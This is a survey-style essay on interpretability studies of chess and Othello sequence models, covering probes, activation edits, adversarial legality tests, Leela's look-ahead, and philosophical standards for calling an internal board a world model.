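In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) found a way to test, without training a probe, how well a chess model tracks the board. They wrote each move in UCI format, as a starting square followed by an ending square, and gave each square its own token. A knight's move from g1 to f3 becomes g1f3.

Suppose a game begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6. White moves next and has a bishop on f1. If the researchers add the token f1, the model's next token predicts where that bishop will go. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An answer of g1 would suggest the model is wrong about which piece is on f1, since bishops don't move sideways. An answer of g2 would suggest it has lost track of White's pawn there. Ordinary chess notation doesn't allow this test, because it would write the bishop's move as Bb5, and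 "B" could mean either of White's bishops.

The researchers trained a 12-layer model on up to 200,000 human games and tested it on positions 51 to 100 moves into new games, counting each player's turn as one move. When they named the piece that the player actually moved next, the model's top answer was legal 97.7% of the time. When they named another piece that could move, it was legal 91.9% of the time. With only 15,000 training games, these figures were 74.0% and 65.5%.

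A model may give a wrong answer because it has the wrong board, because it has the right board but a poor grasp of the rules, or because the named piece has only bad moves, which are rare in training. To test the board separately, Toshniwal and colleagues trained another version in which a letter for the piece sometimes came before the move. They then gave it a game followed by a letter, such as N for knight, and checked whether it answered with the square of a knight that could move. It was right 100% of the time for the kind of piece that moved next in the game and 99.6% of the time for other kinds. This comes closer to testing only the board, though the extra letters also gave the model some help in learning it.

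### Probes and edits in human games

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) examined the model's internal activations. Nanda and colleagues' edits had worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games, and Karvonen suspected that it had been trained on too few games. With chess, he could train on 16 million human games, about 120 times as many.

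The models read ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, like Othello-GPT, and chose legal moves 99.6% of the time. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, did so 99.8% of the time. It also scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at a rating of about 1300. Memorised games can't explain this, since each of 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

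Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to classify it as one of thirteen possible states. The best probes were right on 99.1% of squares for the smaller model and 99.6% for the larger one, compared with about 75% for networks with random weights. At 99.6%, the probes misclassify about one square in every four boards on average, so they get every square right on at least about three quarters of boards. The smaller model's probes were most accurate after layer 6 of 8, and the larger model's didn't reach comparable accuracy until layer 12 of 16.

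Karvonen trained one set of probes on positions after White's moves and another on positions after Black's. Within each set, the label "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes can't show that the model distinguishes "mine" from "yours" rather than White from Black.

To test whether the model uses this board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on its square. If the model was about to move a pawn from c2 to c3, for example, the edit removed "my pawn on c2". The list of moves stayed the same. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the model in each of 5,000 positions and checked them against both boards:

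| Model | Legal with the piece removed | Legal on the real board |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |

An edit could raise the numbers in the first column without changing the model's board, just by making the model less likely to move the pawn on c2, since most moves by other pieces are legal on both boards. The second column helps to rule this out. In the edited 16-layer model, 14.6% of moves were illegal on the real board but only 8.0% were illegal on the edited one, so at least 6.6% of all moves were legal only on the edited board. These moves must land on the empty square or pass through it, as when a queen on d3 moves to c2. The edit therefore did change the model's board, though most of the sampled moves can't be used to test this.

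The edits also had side effects. After Karvonen removed the pawn on c2, the probes read the other pawns less clearly.

### Estimating the players' skill

Karvonen tested whether the model estimates the players' strength by training a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, using positions from turns 25 to 35. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the larger model and 69.3% accurate on a model with random weights. It was most accurate at the last layer, while the board probes peaked at an earlier one. Karvonen suggests that the model first computes the possible moves and then uses its skill estimate to help predict which one comes next.

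Karvonen also computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the model's average activations in 2,000 low-rated games from those in 2,000 high-rated games. Adding or subtracting this vector changed how well the models played against Stockfish. The table gives their scores in percent, counting a draw as half a win:

| Model and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
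| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The skill vector recovered half of the drop from 69.6 to 16.7 on random starts. The model could therefore still play reasonably well from these positions, so the drop does not show that it had learned only familiar ones. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the work of weak players, which leads the model to predict more weak moves. The skill probe supports this explanation, as it classed 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

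### How much can a probe edit change?

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tried similar edits on a 12-layer model trained on 94 million human games in UCI notation. They subtracted the probe's vector for the piece on the square that the model ranked highest. They then added up the probability on all tokens that would be legal without that piece, rather than sampling moves. The edit raised this total from an average of 41.0% to 88.8%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect and left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time.

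This score has the same weakness as the first column of Karvonen's table. If the edit did nothing but remove the favourite square from the model's output, most of the remaining probability would usually be on legal moves anyway. A single worked example is more convincing. After e2e4 d7d5, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to White's pawn on e4 capturing the black pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues then edited only Black's pawns, moving one from d5 back to d7 and another from e7 to e5:

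*u* = *w*(d7, black pawn) + *w*(e5, black pawn) − *w*(d5, black pawn) − *w*(e7, black pawn)

where each *w* is the probe's vector for a black pawn on that square. The edited board leaves the pawn on e4 blocked, with nothing to capture. The model's probability of moving it became negligible, although the edit hadn't touched e4. The model must have used the new positions of the black pawns.

After the edit, the model gave 76% probability to moving the pawn on d2. That move is legal, but the edited board is the position after e2e4 e7e5, where human players usually bring out a knight. The edit seems to have changed which moves the model treated as possible without fully reproducing how it would play from that position.

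The researchers also tried adding the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game. Only 62.0% of the probability was then legal on the later board and 55.0% on the current one. They take this as a sign that such a vector carries too much information. But they added it to the current activations instead of replacing them, so the model received a mixture of two positions, and the poor result isn't surprising. (Vectors from sparse autoencoders did hardly better than no edit.)

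The right strength for an edit is also hard to choose. Davis and Sukthankar, in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits must get weaker as the list of moves gets longer to keep the output valid. Karvonen raised the share of legal moves to about 98% by choosing the best strength separately for each move, which requires knowing the answer in advance.

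Finally, Davis and colleagues compared the model's activations for different move orders that lead to the same board. These activations were more alike than those for randomly chosen positions, by 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in the early layers and more than 5 in some of the deepest. The researchers conclude that the model represents the position regardless of how it was reached. However, they used only boards that came up at least ten times in 200,000 sequences, which are probably mostly early positions. Different move orders that lead to such a board have a lot in common besides the board, including the stage of the game, so a comparison with similar boards at the same stage would be a better test.

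### Opponents that provoke illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity tested chess models by playing against them. They call a model *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. One illegal reply is enough to show a model is unsound, so the test avoids the probability threshold that made the compression and distinction tests hard to interpret for models of skilled play.

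They trained 24 models with the same 12-layer design and 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish against other chess programs, and 16 million human games, the last two collected by Karvonen. The objectives were:

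- ordinary prediction of the next token;
- prediction of all legal next tokens, with equal probability on each;
- each of these two combined with training a linear board probe together with the model.

In each test game, the model played Black and always chose its most probable move. White was a program that played only legal moves, and some of these programs chose moves to induce errors. The strongest one tried each legal move and chose the one that led the model to give an illegal reply the highest probability. Another chose the move that made the board probe most wrong. Balogh and Jelasity compared these with an opponent that played the move to which the model gave the lowest probability, one that played at random, and a friendly one that played the move with the highest probability.

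They played 1,000 games against each opponent, each starting from the first ten moves of a different training game. The table shows the failure rate, in percent, of the model trained on 10 million random games with the ordinary objective. "Wrong ending" means the model mistakenly predicted the end of the game. The last column is the total minus the two published causes.

| Opponent | All failures | Illegal move | Wrong ending | Rest |
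|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks an illegal reply | 97.2 | 44.5 | 50.2 | 2.5 |
| Plays at random | 67.3 | 9.3 | 16.4 | 41.6 |
| Seeks probe errors | 54.1 | 13.4 | 38.2 | 2.5 |
| Plays the least likely move | 51.6 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 22.3 |
| Plays the most likely move | 17.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

The model is unsound. It chose a legal move 99.86% of the time on ordinary test games, yet the strongest opponent beat it in nearly every game. More than half of those wins came from mistakes about whether the game had ended. Balogh and Jelasity rightly count these as broken rules, since the rules of chess define when a game ends, but failing to recognise checkmate or a draw is a narrower fault than losing track of the pieces.

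The 67.3% figure for random play is even more misleading when read as a rate of illegal moves. Illegal moves account for 9.3 points, roughly what an error rate of 0.14% per move would produce over a long game. Most of the rest probably comes from games that went on too long. The training games had at most 150 moves, and the researchers found that many models suddenly became unreliable beyond that point. The last column fits this explanation, because its values are large only for the two opponents whose games averaged about 100 moves, compared with 44 to 52 for the other three.

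Balogh and Jelasity take the sudden failures as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board independent of the game's length. A simpler explanation is that a model of this design learns a separate vector for each position in the token sequence, and the vectors for positions after the 150th move received no training. Some of the models they trained with another method of marking position could continue past that limit.

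The model trained on 16 million human games with the ordinary objective was much harder to beat. It failed in 10.7% of games against random play and in just under 40% against the strongest opponent. Part of this robustness may come from shorter games, which give the model fewer chances to make a mistake. Its games against the random opponent lasted about 50 moves, half as long as those of the model trained on 10 million random games, probably because it checkmated the opponent sooner.

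When Balogh and Jelasity replaced the opening with 60 random legal moves, the same model failed in 49.5% of games against random play and 86.4% against the strongest opponent. Karvonen's explanation for poor play after random moves doesn't account for these failures, since weak players make legal moves too.

### Does the decoded board drive the predictions?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude from four kinds of evidence that, in most of their models, the board state that probes decode has no causal effect on move predictions.

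One opponent chose moves to cause probe errors. If the model relied on the decoded board, corrupting that board should cause many illegal moves. This opponent made the probes much less accurate, but it won less often than random play, as the table above shows.

The breakdown of failures weakens this argument considerably. When only illegal moves are counted, the opponent that seeks probe errors did better than random play (13.4% against 9.3%), in games less than half as long. The same holds for 11 of the 12 models trained on random games, though one of those differences is tiny. Random play won more games overall mainly because its games ran past the length limit. These results remove most of the evidence that wrong boards and illegal moves are unrelated. They don't prove that the wrong board caused the illegal moves, because a position can be hard for both the probe and the model.

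*Illegal moves that fit the decoded board.* A model that relies on a wrong board should make moves that are legal on that board. Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the illegal moves caused by the same opponent were legal on the decoded board. For the models trained on 500,000 games with the ordinary objective, 30 to 39% were, compared with only 14.4% for the model trained on 10 million random games.

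So most of that model's errors don't come from the board that the probe reads. The model could be using a correct board but applying the rules badly. The most common errors include trying to move a piece that can't move, perhaps because its king is in check, and the models trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves.

Training the probe and the model together raised the probe's accuracy to practically 100% on the larger datasets, but hardly changed how often the models failed. On 10 million random games, the strongest opponent won 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without joint training. This is evidence against the idea that poor board tracking held the model back, but not against the idea that the model uses a board representation.

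Balogh and Jelasity compared two gradients with respect to the activations after the last layer. One is the direction of change that most increases the probe's error, and the other is the direction that most increases the error of the predicted token. They measured the cosine distance between them, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so perpendicular directions score 1. The averages for the 24 models ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, so small changes at the last layer to what the probe reads would have almost no effect on the prediction.

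This is the strongest of the four, but it concerns only that layer. After it, the model only computes a final weighted sum for each token. The model can't use that sum to determine from the positions of all the pieces whether a bishop's path is clear or a king is in check, so earlier layers must already have done so. Any board representation that remains at the end may be left over from that earlier computation.

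### Why the studies disagree

Karvonen's edits changed the predicted moves, while Balogh and Jelasity found little connection between the board and the predictions. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Karvonen | Balogh and Jelasity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | middle and late layers | last layer |
| Notation | ordinary, one character at a time | UCI, one square at a time |
| Probe labels | separate probes for White's and Black's turns | one probe with white and black pieces |
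| Training games | 16 million human games | six datasets, including the same human games |
| Test | edits to the activations | gradients and hostile opponents |

The training games can't explain the whole conflict, because one of Balogh and Jelasity's datasets is Karvonen's. Their model for that dataset had the lowest gradient distance, 0.966, but its gradients were still nearly perpendicular.

Notation could plausibly affect whether edits work. A UCI move gives the square a piece has left, but the model must infer the type of piece from earlier moves. In ordinary notation, "Nf3" identifies the piece as a knight but doesn't give its starting square. Davis and colleagues used UCI, with the same design and number of layers as Balogh and Jelasity, and labelled pieces as white or black. Their edit to Black's pawns worked, so neither UCI nor these labels prevent edits from working.

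The labels may have made the probes less accurate, however. The ordinary probe on Balogh and Jelasity's human-game model was right on 97.0% of squares, which is nearly two wrong squares per board, compared with one in every four boards for Karvonen's best probe. Balogh and Jelasity describe their probes as comparable to Karvonen's, which is true of the ones trained together with the model but not of this one.

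That leaves the layer and the kind of test as possible explanations, and Karvonen's results suggest it is the layer. The table shows the percentage of moves that were legal on the edited board when Karvonen edited a single layer of the smaller model. Without an edit, 41.0% were legal.

| Edited layer | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7.7% |
| Layer 2 | 23.0% |
| Layer 3 | 47.6% |
| Layer 4 | 73.4% |
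| Layer 5 | 85.5% |
| Layer 6 | 77.2% |
| Layer 7 | 56.8% |
| Layer 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the last layer had almost no effect, as expected from the gradient test, but editing layer 5 worked nearly as well as editing several layers together. Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. If Balogh and Jelasity had tested only the last layer of Karvonen's model, they might well have concluded that its board representation has no effect.

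The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A chess model can use its board representation in the middle layers even if the representation at the last layer has no effect on its predictions. It can also use the board and still be unsound, because it applies the rules imperfectly or handles unusual positions badly. Tests at one layer are not enough to support Balogh and Jelasity's general claim about causality.

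Still, the successful edits all come from models trained on human games. Nobody seems to have tried editing the middle layers of chess models trained on random games. Editing those layers in Balogh and Jelasity's models would be a direct test, as would repeating their gradient comparison at each layer.

### Networks that receive the board

Some chess networks receive the current position as input, so they don't need to track the board. The question is then whether they choose a move by working out what might happen next or by recognising patterns where a certain move is usually right.

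In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches many continuations, but they used only the network that suggests moves. This network processes a position once and outputs a probability for each move. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters.

This network gives each of the 64 squares its own residual stream and applies the same weights to all of them, so a rule it learns for one square can apply to any other. Othello-GPT has to fit the whole board into one vector, so it needs different neurons to apply the same rule to different squares.

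The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. In their main example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

To test this, they made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both positions and copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original run. In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's destination square (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the changed square, the most influential square in each puzzle cut the log odds by an average of only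 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

These results are good evidence that Leela considers future moves in some positions, but they don't show how often, because the researchers chose hard puzzles that it solves. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that Leela looks up to seven moves ahead and considers more than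 one line of play, but that this look-ahead depends strongly on the position. Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee a good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets" and argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, followed the computation through a newer Leela network in more detail. They trained replacements for its attention layers and MLPs that use only a few active features at a time, then changed features to see which affected a given move. Many features are easy to describe. One was active only on squares that the player's own knight could reach, but on just 61% of them. Another marks squares from which the opponent's queen threatens checkmate in one move. Its activations were correct 67% of the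 time, but it covered only 10% of such squares. The researchers attribute the low coverage to several narrower features each detecting some of the cases. This resembles how Othello-GPT's neurons divide up board patterns.

They also traced a mistake in a position where White could checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela gave this move 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. Some features correctly represented that White's bishop on d3 protects h7, but others seem to have overweighted a defensive concern around White's pawn on g2. Changing these features had effects that fit this explanation, though the researchers present it only as a possible cause. They also found that Leela evaluates candidate moves in parallel, along largely separate paths.

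So Leela seems to combine look-ahead with many specialised features. Another network suggests that such a combination can work badly in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a 270-million-parameter transformer that also chooses moves without an external search. The transformer plays ordinary chess at a rating of 2750, which is grandmaster level, but drops to near amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. It receives the full position in both games, and the pieces move the same way, so a failure to track the board can't explain the drop. Much of its strength must depend on the kinds of position that arise from the usual start.

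Lomasov and colleagues also trained probes to recognise strategic ideas from the network's activations. For knight outposts, advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away, the best method's accuracy fell from 83.6% in ordinary chess to 72.4% in Chess960. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they trained these probes on ordinary chess positions, so their accuracy could have fallen even if the network still represented the idea. New probes trained on Chess960 positions had about the same accuracy, 72.5%, but this is a weak check because there were only 40 positions for each idea.

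## What counts as a world model, and what board games can show about language models

The chess network that drops from grandmaster to near amateur level in Chess960 receives the full board in both standard chess and Chess960. Whether it has a model of chess depends on what we require of a model, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that "world model" has no precise definition. People who disagree about Othello-GPT often accept the same experimental results but apply different standards. Some look for an internal state that the network uses, some for consistent behaviour across openings and tasks, and some for a compact model that could simulate the game.

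### A state that the network uses

Most of the Othello work relies on a standard that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to make exact. Let *w* be a game in progress, α(*w*) the list of moves that the network receives, and *f* the part of the network up to some layer. Let φ(*w*) be a simpler description of the game, such as the current board. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, satisfies

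*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

Running the moves through the early layers and applying the probe must give the same board as following the game, or a good approximation of it.

This would be too easy to satisfy by itself, so they add further conditions:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result. In Othello, simple facts about the moves give about 80% of squares, while linear probes on the activations give over 99%.
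- It is *emergent* if no simple function of the output gives the same result. Even a perfect prediction of the next move doesn't reveal the Othello board, since different boards can share the same legal moves.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. Othello-GPT's predicted moves change to suit an edited board.

They call a world model *causally complete* if it determines the whole output. Othello is unusually well suited to such a model, because a board coded as mine/yours/empty determines the legal moves, and random training games leave nothing else to predict. They doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT, and they expect general-purpose systems to have at most *local* world models, which work only for certain kinds of input.

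The definition doesn't require a network to simulate the effects of moves, and it allows for heuristics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think that many networks, including Othello-GPT, combine a world model with heuristics. In such a network, the world model explains only part of the behaviour.

To explain why it matters to look inside a system, they imagine a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences. They think it is unhelpful to call this a model of the game. In their experience, people who argue about world models want to know how a system works and whether it will also perform well on unfamiliar inputs.

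Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, explain why a successful probe doesn't show that a network represents what the probe decodes. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a sophisticated enough device might decode the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. The paper lists three criteria for representation from the philosophical literature: the activations must carry the information, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be able to misrepresent. Othello-GPT seems to meet the last criterion too, since its early layers sometimes represent a disc as "yours" when it is "mine". Millière and Buckner call the Othello experiments tentative evidence that transformers can acquire world models in toy domains.

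Yuan and Søgaard also argue from internal representations. Chawla and colleagues go further and write that recent work has converged on this sense of "world model", citing Millière and Buckner and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. That seems premature, because Millière and Buckner also mention consistency with the dynamics of the real world in their definition, and Mitchell asks for much more than a state that a probe can read.

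### Consistent behaviour

Vafa and colleagues judge a model by its behavior. In 2024 they tested its predictions after different openings, and in 2025 they tested how it generalized from a few examples of a new task.

The 2025 test is based on the *no-free-lunch theorem*. No learning method does better than another when averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data. A method that does well with little data must therefore favour certain functions, and one that has learned a world model should favour functions of that world's state. The paper draws a comparison with astronomy, where Kepler's geometric patterns predicted the planets' orbits, but Newton's laws also explained forces and applied to new problems.

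They object to probes for two reasons. First, a network's activations may contain several descriptions of a position, such as the full board and the next-move grouping, and a probe can find one even if the network relies on another. Second, probe results depend on the choice of labels, as the switch from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" showed, while the new-task test depends only on which openings lead to the same board. They also object to judging a model on a single task, as their own 2024 tests did, because people use large general-purpose models for many new tasks.

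Edits answer much of the first objection because they test which description the predictions follow. The result of the new-task test also depends on the fine-tuning, so the test seems better suited to measuring how easily a world model transfers than to testing whether one exists.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, combine the two standards. In their weak sense, a network has a world model if its activations reveal the state of the world. In their strong sense, the model must also be coherent, affect the output and support generalisation to new situations. They count an Othello model trained on enough random games as an example of the strong sense. But they describe coherence as having one consistent model instead of many local fragments. The random-game model behaves consistently, while the study of its neurons suggests that its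 computation consists largely of local fragments. Whether it qualifies depends on which of these "coherent" refers to.

### A compact model that could simulate

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes the world models behind human understanding as compressed models of how things work, which capture causes and which a person can run to make predictions. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, who orders models by the questions they can answer. Her examples come from the solar system:

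| Model | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | only the questions stored in it |
| Map | which planet is closest to the Sun |
| Orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) | where the planets will be tomorrow |
| Simulator | how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier |

Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, applies these ideas to Othello-GPT. The original two-layer probes didn't impress her, because they might have computed the board themselves. She reconsidered after the linear-probe result, which she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove. She accepts that the internal board affects the model's predictions and is relevant to the task.

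The 2024 report on heuristics makes her hesitate. If its conjecture is right, she writes, the model is less like an orrery than like Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles he used to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions would be mostly accurate, but it would be neither efficient nor abstract. For example, she says, it couldn't easily adapt to a 10×10 board.

The comparison is apt, but it is more about how compact a model is than about which questions it can be used to answer. Epicycles also predict where the planets will be tomorrow, so they belong next to the orrery on Andreas's scale. In the same way, one can add a legal move to Othello-GPT's input and read the next board with a probe. Efficiency is also less clear than Mitchell suggests. She explains "algorithmically efficient" as not taking too much work to use. The network uses the heuristics to compute the board, and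 once it has the board, a later neuron can check a line of discs with a simple weighted sum.

Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares on a 10×10 board, so it would fail there whatever it had learned. A fairer test would be to add the tokens, train the model on a small number of 10×10 games, and compare it with a network that had never learned Othello. If the model had learned anything general about flanking, it should learn the larger game faster.

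*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) instead requires a world model to be a learned system for updating a state. The state must summarise more than the current observation, change over time in ways that help predict what comes next, and reflect the effects of actions. Othello-GPT's board representation meets these conditions when compared from move to move. However, the network has too few layers to compute each board from the finished previous one, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a system that updates a state.

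Mitchell cares about compactness mainly because of what happens in new situations. A large network can store a huge number of specific rules that together may look like a human's world model until a situation is unfamiliar enough. She guesses that changing environments and limited working memory, speed and energy force people to form abstract models. Machines may need similar constraints to do the same.

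### What philosophers require for understanding

Philosophers have mostly discussed whether networks understand anything, and several treat understanding as a matter of degree or kind. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three levels. A network has *conceptual* understanding if it recognises the same thing under different descriptions, *state-of-the-world* understanding if it represents facts and keeps track of changes, and *principled* understanding if it has a compact circuit that connects facts it would otherwise have to memorise. An internal Othello board fits state-of-the-world understanding well. The heuristics finding suggests that Othello-GPT lacks principled understanding, at least in how it works out who owns each disc. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the higher levels coexist with crude heuristics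 in the same network, so one would have to assess a network's understanding separately for each task.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that understanding requires an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions. Following Daniel Dennett, he counts a regularity as real if some description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts better than chance. A rough calculation suggests that Othello-GPT meets this standard. Its 20 million training games contain about 1.2 billion positions, or 48 for each of its 25 million parameters, and it predicts legal moves in positions it never saw. But a page of ordinary code can also predict legal moves, so a far shorter description than the network exists.

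Freeborn proposes that deep networks typically have a *fractured* understanding. On this view, they rely on many fragments that work locally, and their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of what they model. Othello-GPT seems to rely on such fragments, but its variables seem to match the game, since "mine", "yours" and "empty" are natural terms for it.

*Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) takes a more generous view, arguing that a model trained to predict moves comes to understand the game because understanding it is the best way to predict the next move. But training need not find the best way. It only has to find something that predicts well within eight layers, and many local rules may be enough.

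### Two tables and a careless player

Three invented cases help separate the standards. The *sequence table* has a row for every possible sequence of Othello moves, and each row lists the legal replies. The *rule table* stores a board and applies a complete list of rules about particular squares. Both tables are always correct. The *careless player* is a person who knows the rules but sometimes makes mistakes.

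| | Has a state and uses it | Treats equivalent openings alike | Uses the board in new tasks | Compact and adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence table | no | yes | no | no |
| Rule table | yes | yes | depends on how it learns | no |
| Careless player | yes | not reliably | yes | yes |

The sequence table resembles "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 hypothetical system that imitates intelligence with a giant list of memorised responses. An Othello table would be huge, since there are about 25 million possible ten-move openings, roughly one for every parameter in Othello-GPT, and the number keeps growing after that. Yet a complete table would get perfect scores on the 2024 compression and distinction tests, which only compare the continuations that a model accepts. This is a serious problem for any standard based purely on predicted moves.

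The table would fail the other tests. Training it to give one row a new label would not change the label of another row with the same board. A linear probe could memorise the board for each row in its training data, but it would fail on new games because what it memorised would not apply to other rows.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that Othello-GPT can't be such a table, because it still predicted legal moves after training without a quarter of the possible games. A table returns only what someone has put in, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Some critics of language models suggest *approximate* retrieval instead, where the system groups a new input with similar ones and reuses their answer. Yetman replies that such groups themselves represent what the inputs have in common. This seems right for Othello, because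 a system that grouped together exactly the openings that lead to the same board would already be representing the board.

The rule table is harder to dismiss as a world model. It would list the 960 board patterns and the discs to flip for each, so it could play out any game of Othello. It has a state and uses it, and it treats equivalent openings alike because its output depends only on the board.

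The rule table lacks generality. A 10×10 board would require 2,148 rules, while a program that loops over the squares in each direction would only need a new board size. Still, it would be odd to deny that the table models ordinary Othello. Someone who denies it probably wants a model of flanking itself, which would apply to any board. The rules that Othello-GPT uses to guess the owner of a disc are both local and fallible, which are separate shortcomings.

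A careless player does badly on strict behavioural tests. The compression test makes about 1,500 checks for each pair of openings, so a person who wrongly rejected one legal move in 1,000 would pass only 22% of pairs. Yet this person could explain the rules, spot the mistakes afterwards and play on a larger board.

Yetman generalises the point with the example of a driver called Maha, who has to pick up her children from school along an unfamiliar route. She might succeed without a map by always turning right, if that happens to work in her town, or fail with a perfect map because of roadworks. Neither outcome shows whether she has a map, so Yetman thinks one has to examine a system's internals to find out whether it has a world model.

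Linguists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows, from *performance*, what they do with it on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner argue that good performance may hide a lack of competence, and that errors don't necessarily prove one. They also argue that anyone who blames errors on limited memory or attention needs independent evidence, because otherwise one could defend any theory this way. One could test the careless player by putting a real board on the table and seeing whether the mistakes stop. A similar test for Othello-GPT would be to find positions where its top guess is illegal, correct any wrong squares in its internal board, and see whether the guess becomes legal.

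### Reasons to extend the results to language models

At a minimum, Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict the next token can develop and use an internal state that no one described to it. This result matters because some critics think the training method itself prevents world models. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that language models of this kind lack world models in principle. Othello-GPT is a counterexample if a usable internal state counts as a world model, but not if a world model must let a system plan by simulating its actions.

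Researchers have also found readable boards in larger and smaller versions of the network, in chess models trained on human games, and in models that had to learn two sets of rules at once. Chawla and colleagues take these results, together with findings from language models, as a sign that sequence models generally represent hidden states in this way.

Some experiments on language models resemble the Othello edits. Millière and Buckner describe one from 2021 by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who fine-tuned language models on instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. They took two texts, each describing the emptying of a different beaker, and combined the activations in a way that should represent both beakers as empty. The model then wrote instructions consistent with two empty beakers more often than it did from either text alone, though not always. The same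 method failed on networks with random weights. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the beakers' state, but only for a narrow kind of text and after fine-tuning.

Some evidence also comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use. Van Duijn and colleagues report a 2025 study in which the model represented possible rhyme words before it started the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the line changed. The study shows that a language model can represent where a sentence is going and use that representation while writing it, though a planned word is much simpler than the state of a world.

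Some maps decoded from a network are weaker evidence of a world model than others. Researchers have decoded the coordinates of cities from the language model Llama 2, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that simple statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world. More work is needed to show that the network learned the map by processing the text, rather than merely passing on those statistics.

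### Reasons for caution

Othello is a closed, deterministic world that the list of moves describes completely, and mistakes about the board soon lead to wrong predictions. Text leaves out most of the world. Millière and Buckner name two conditions for a language model to form a world model. The text must contain enough information to form one, and the pressure to predict the next word must be strong enough to make the network do so. Othello was almost certain to meet both conditions. A network trained on language may reduce its errors for a long time with shortcuts, and reorganising itself around a world model may be difficult.

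Freeborn adds that one should first ask whether a language model understands language, and only then whether this lets it understand the world that language describes. The two questions merge for Othello-GPT, because its tokens are the squares where discs go.

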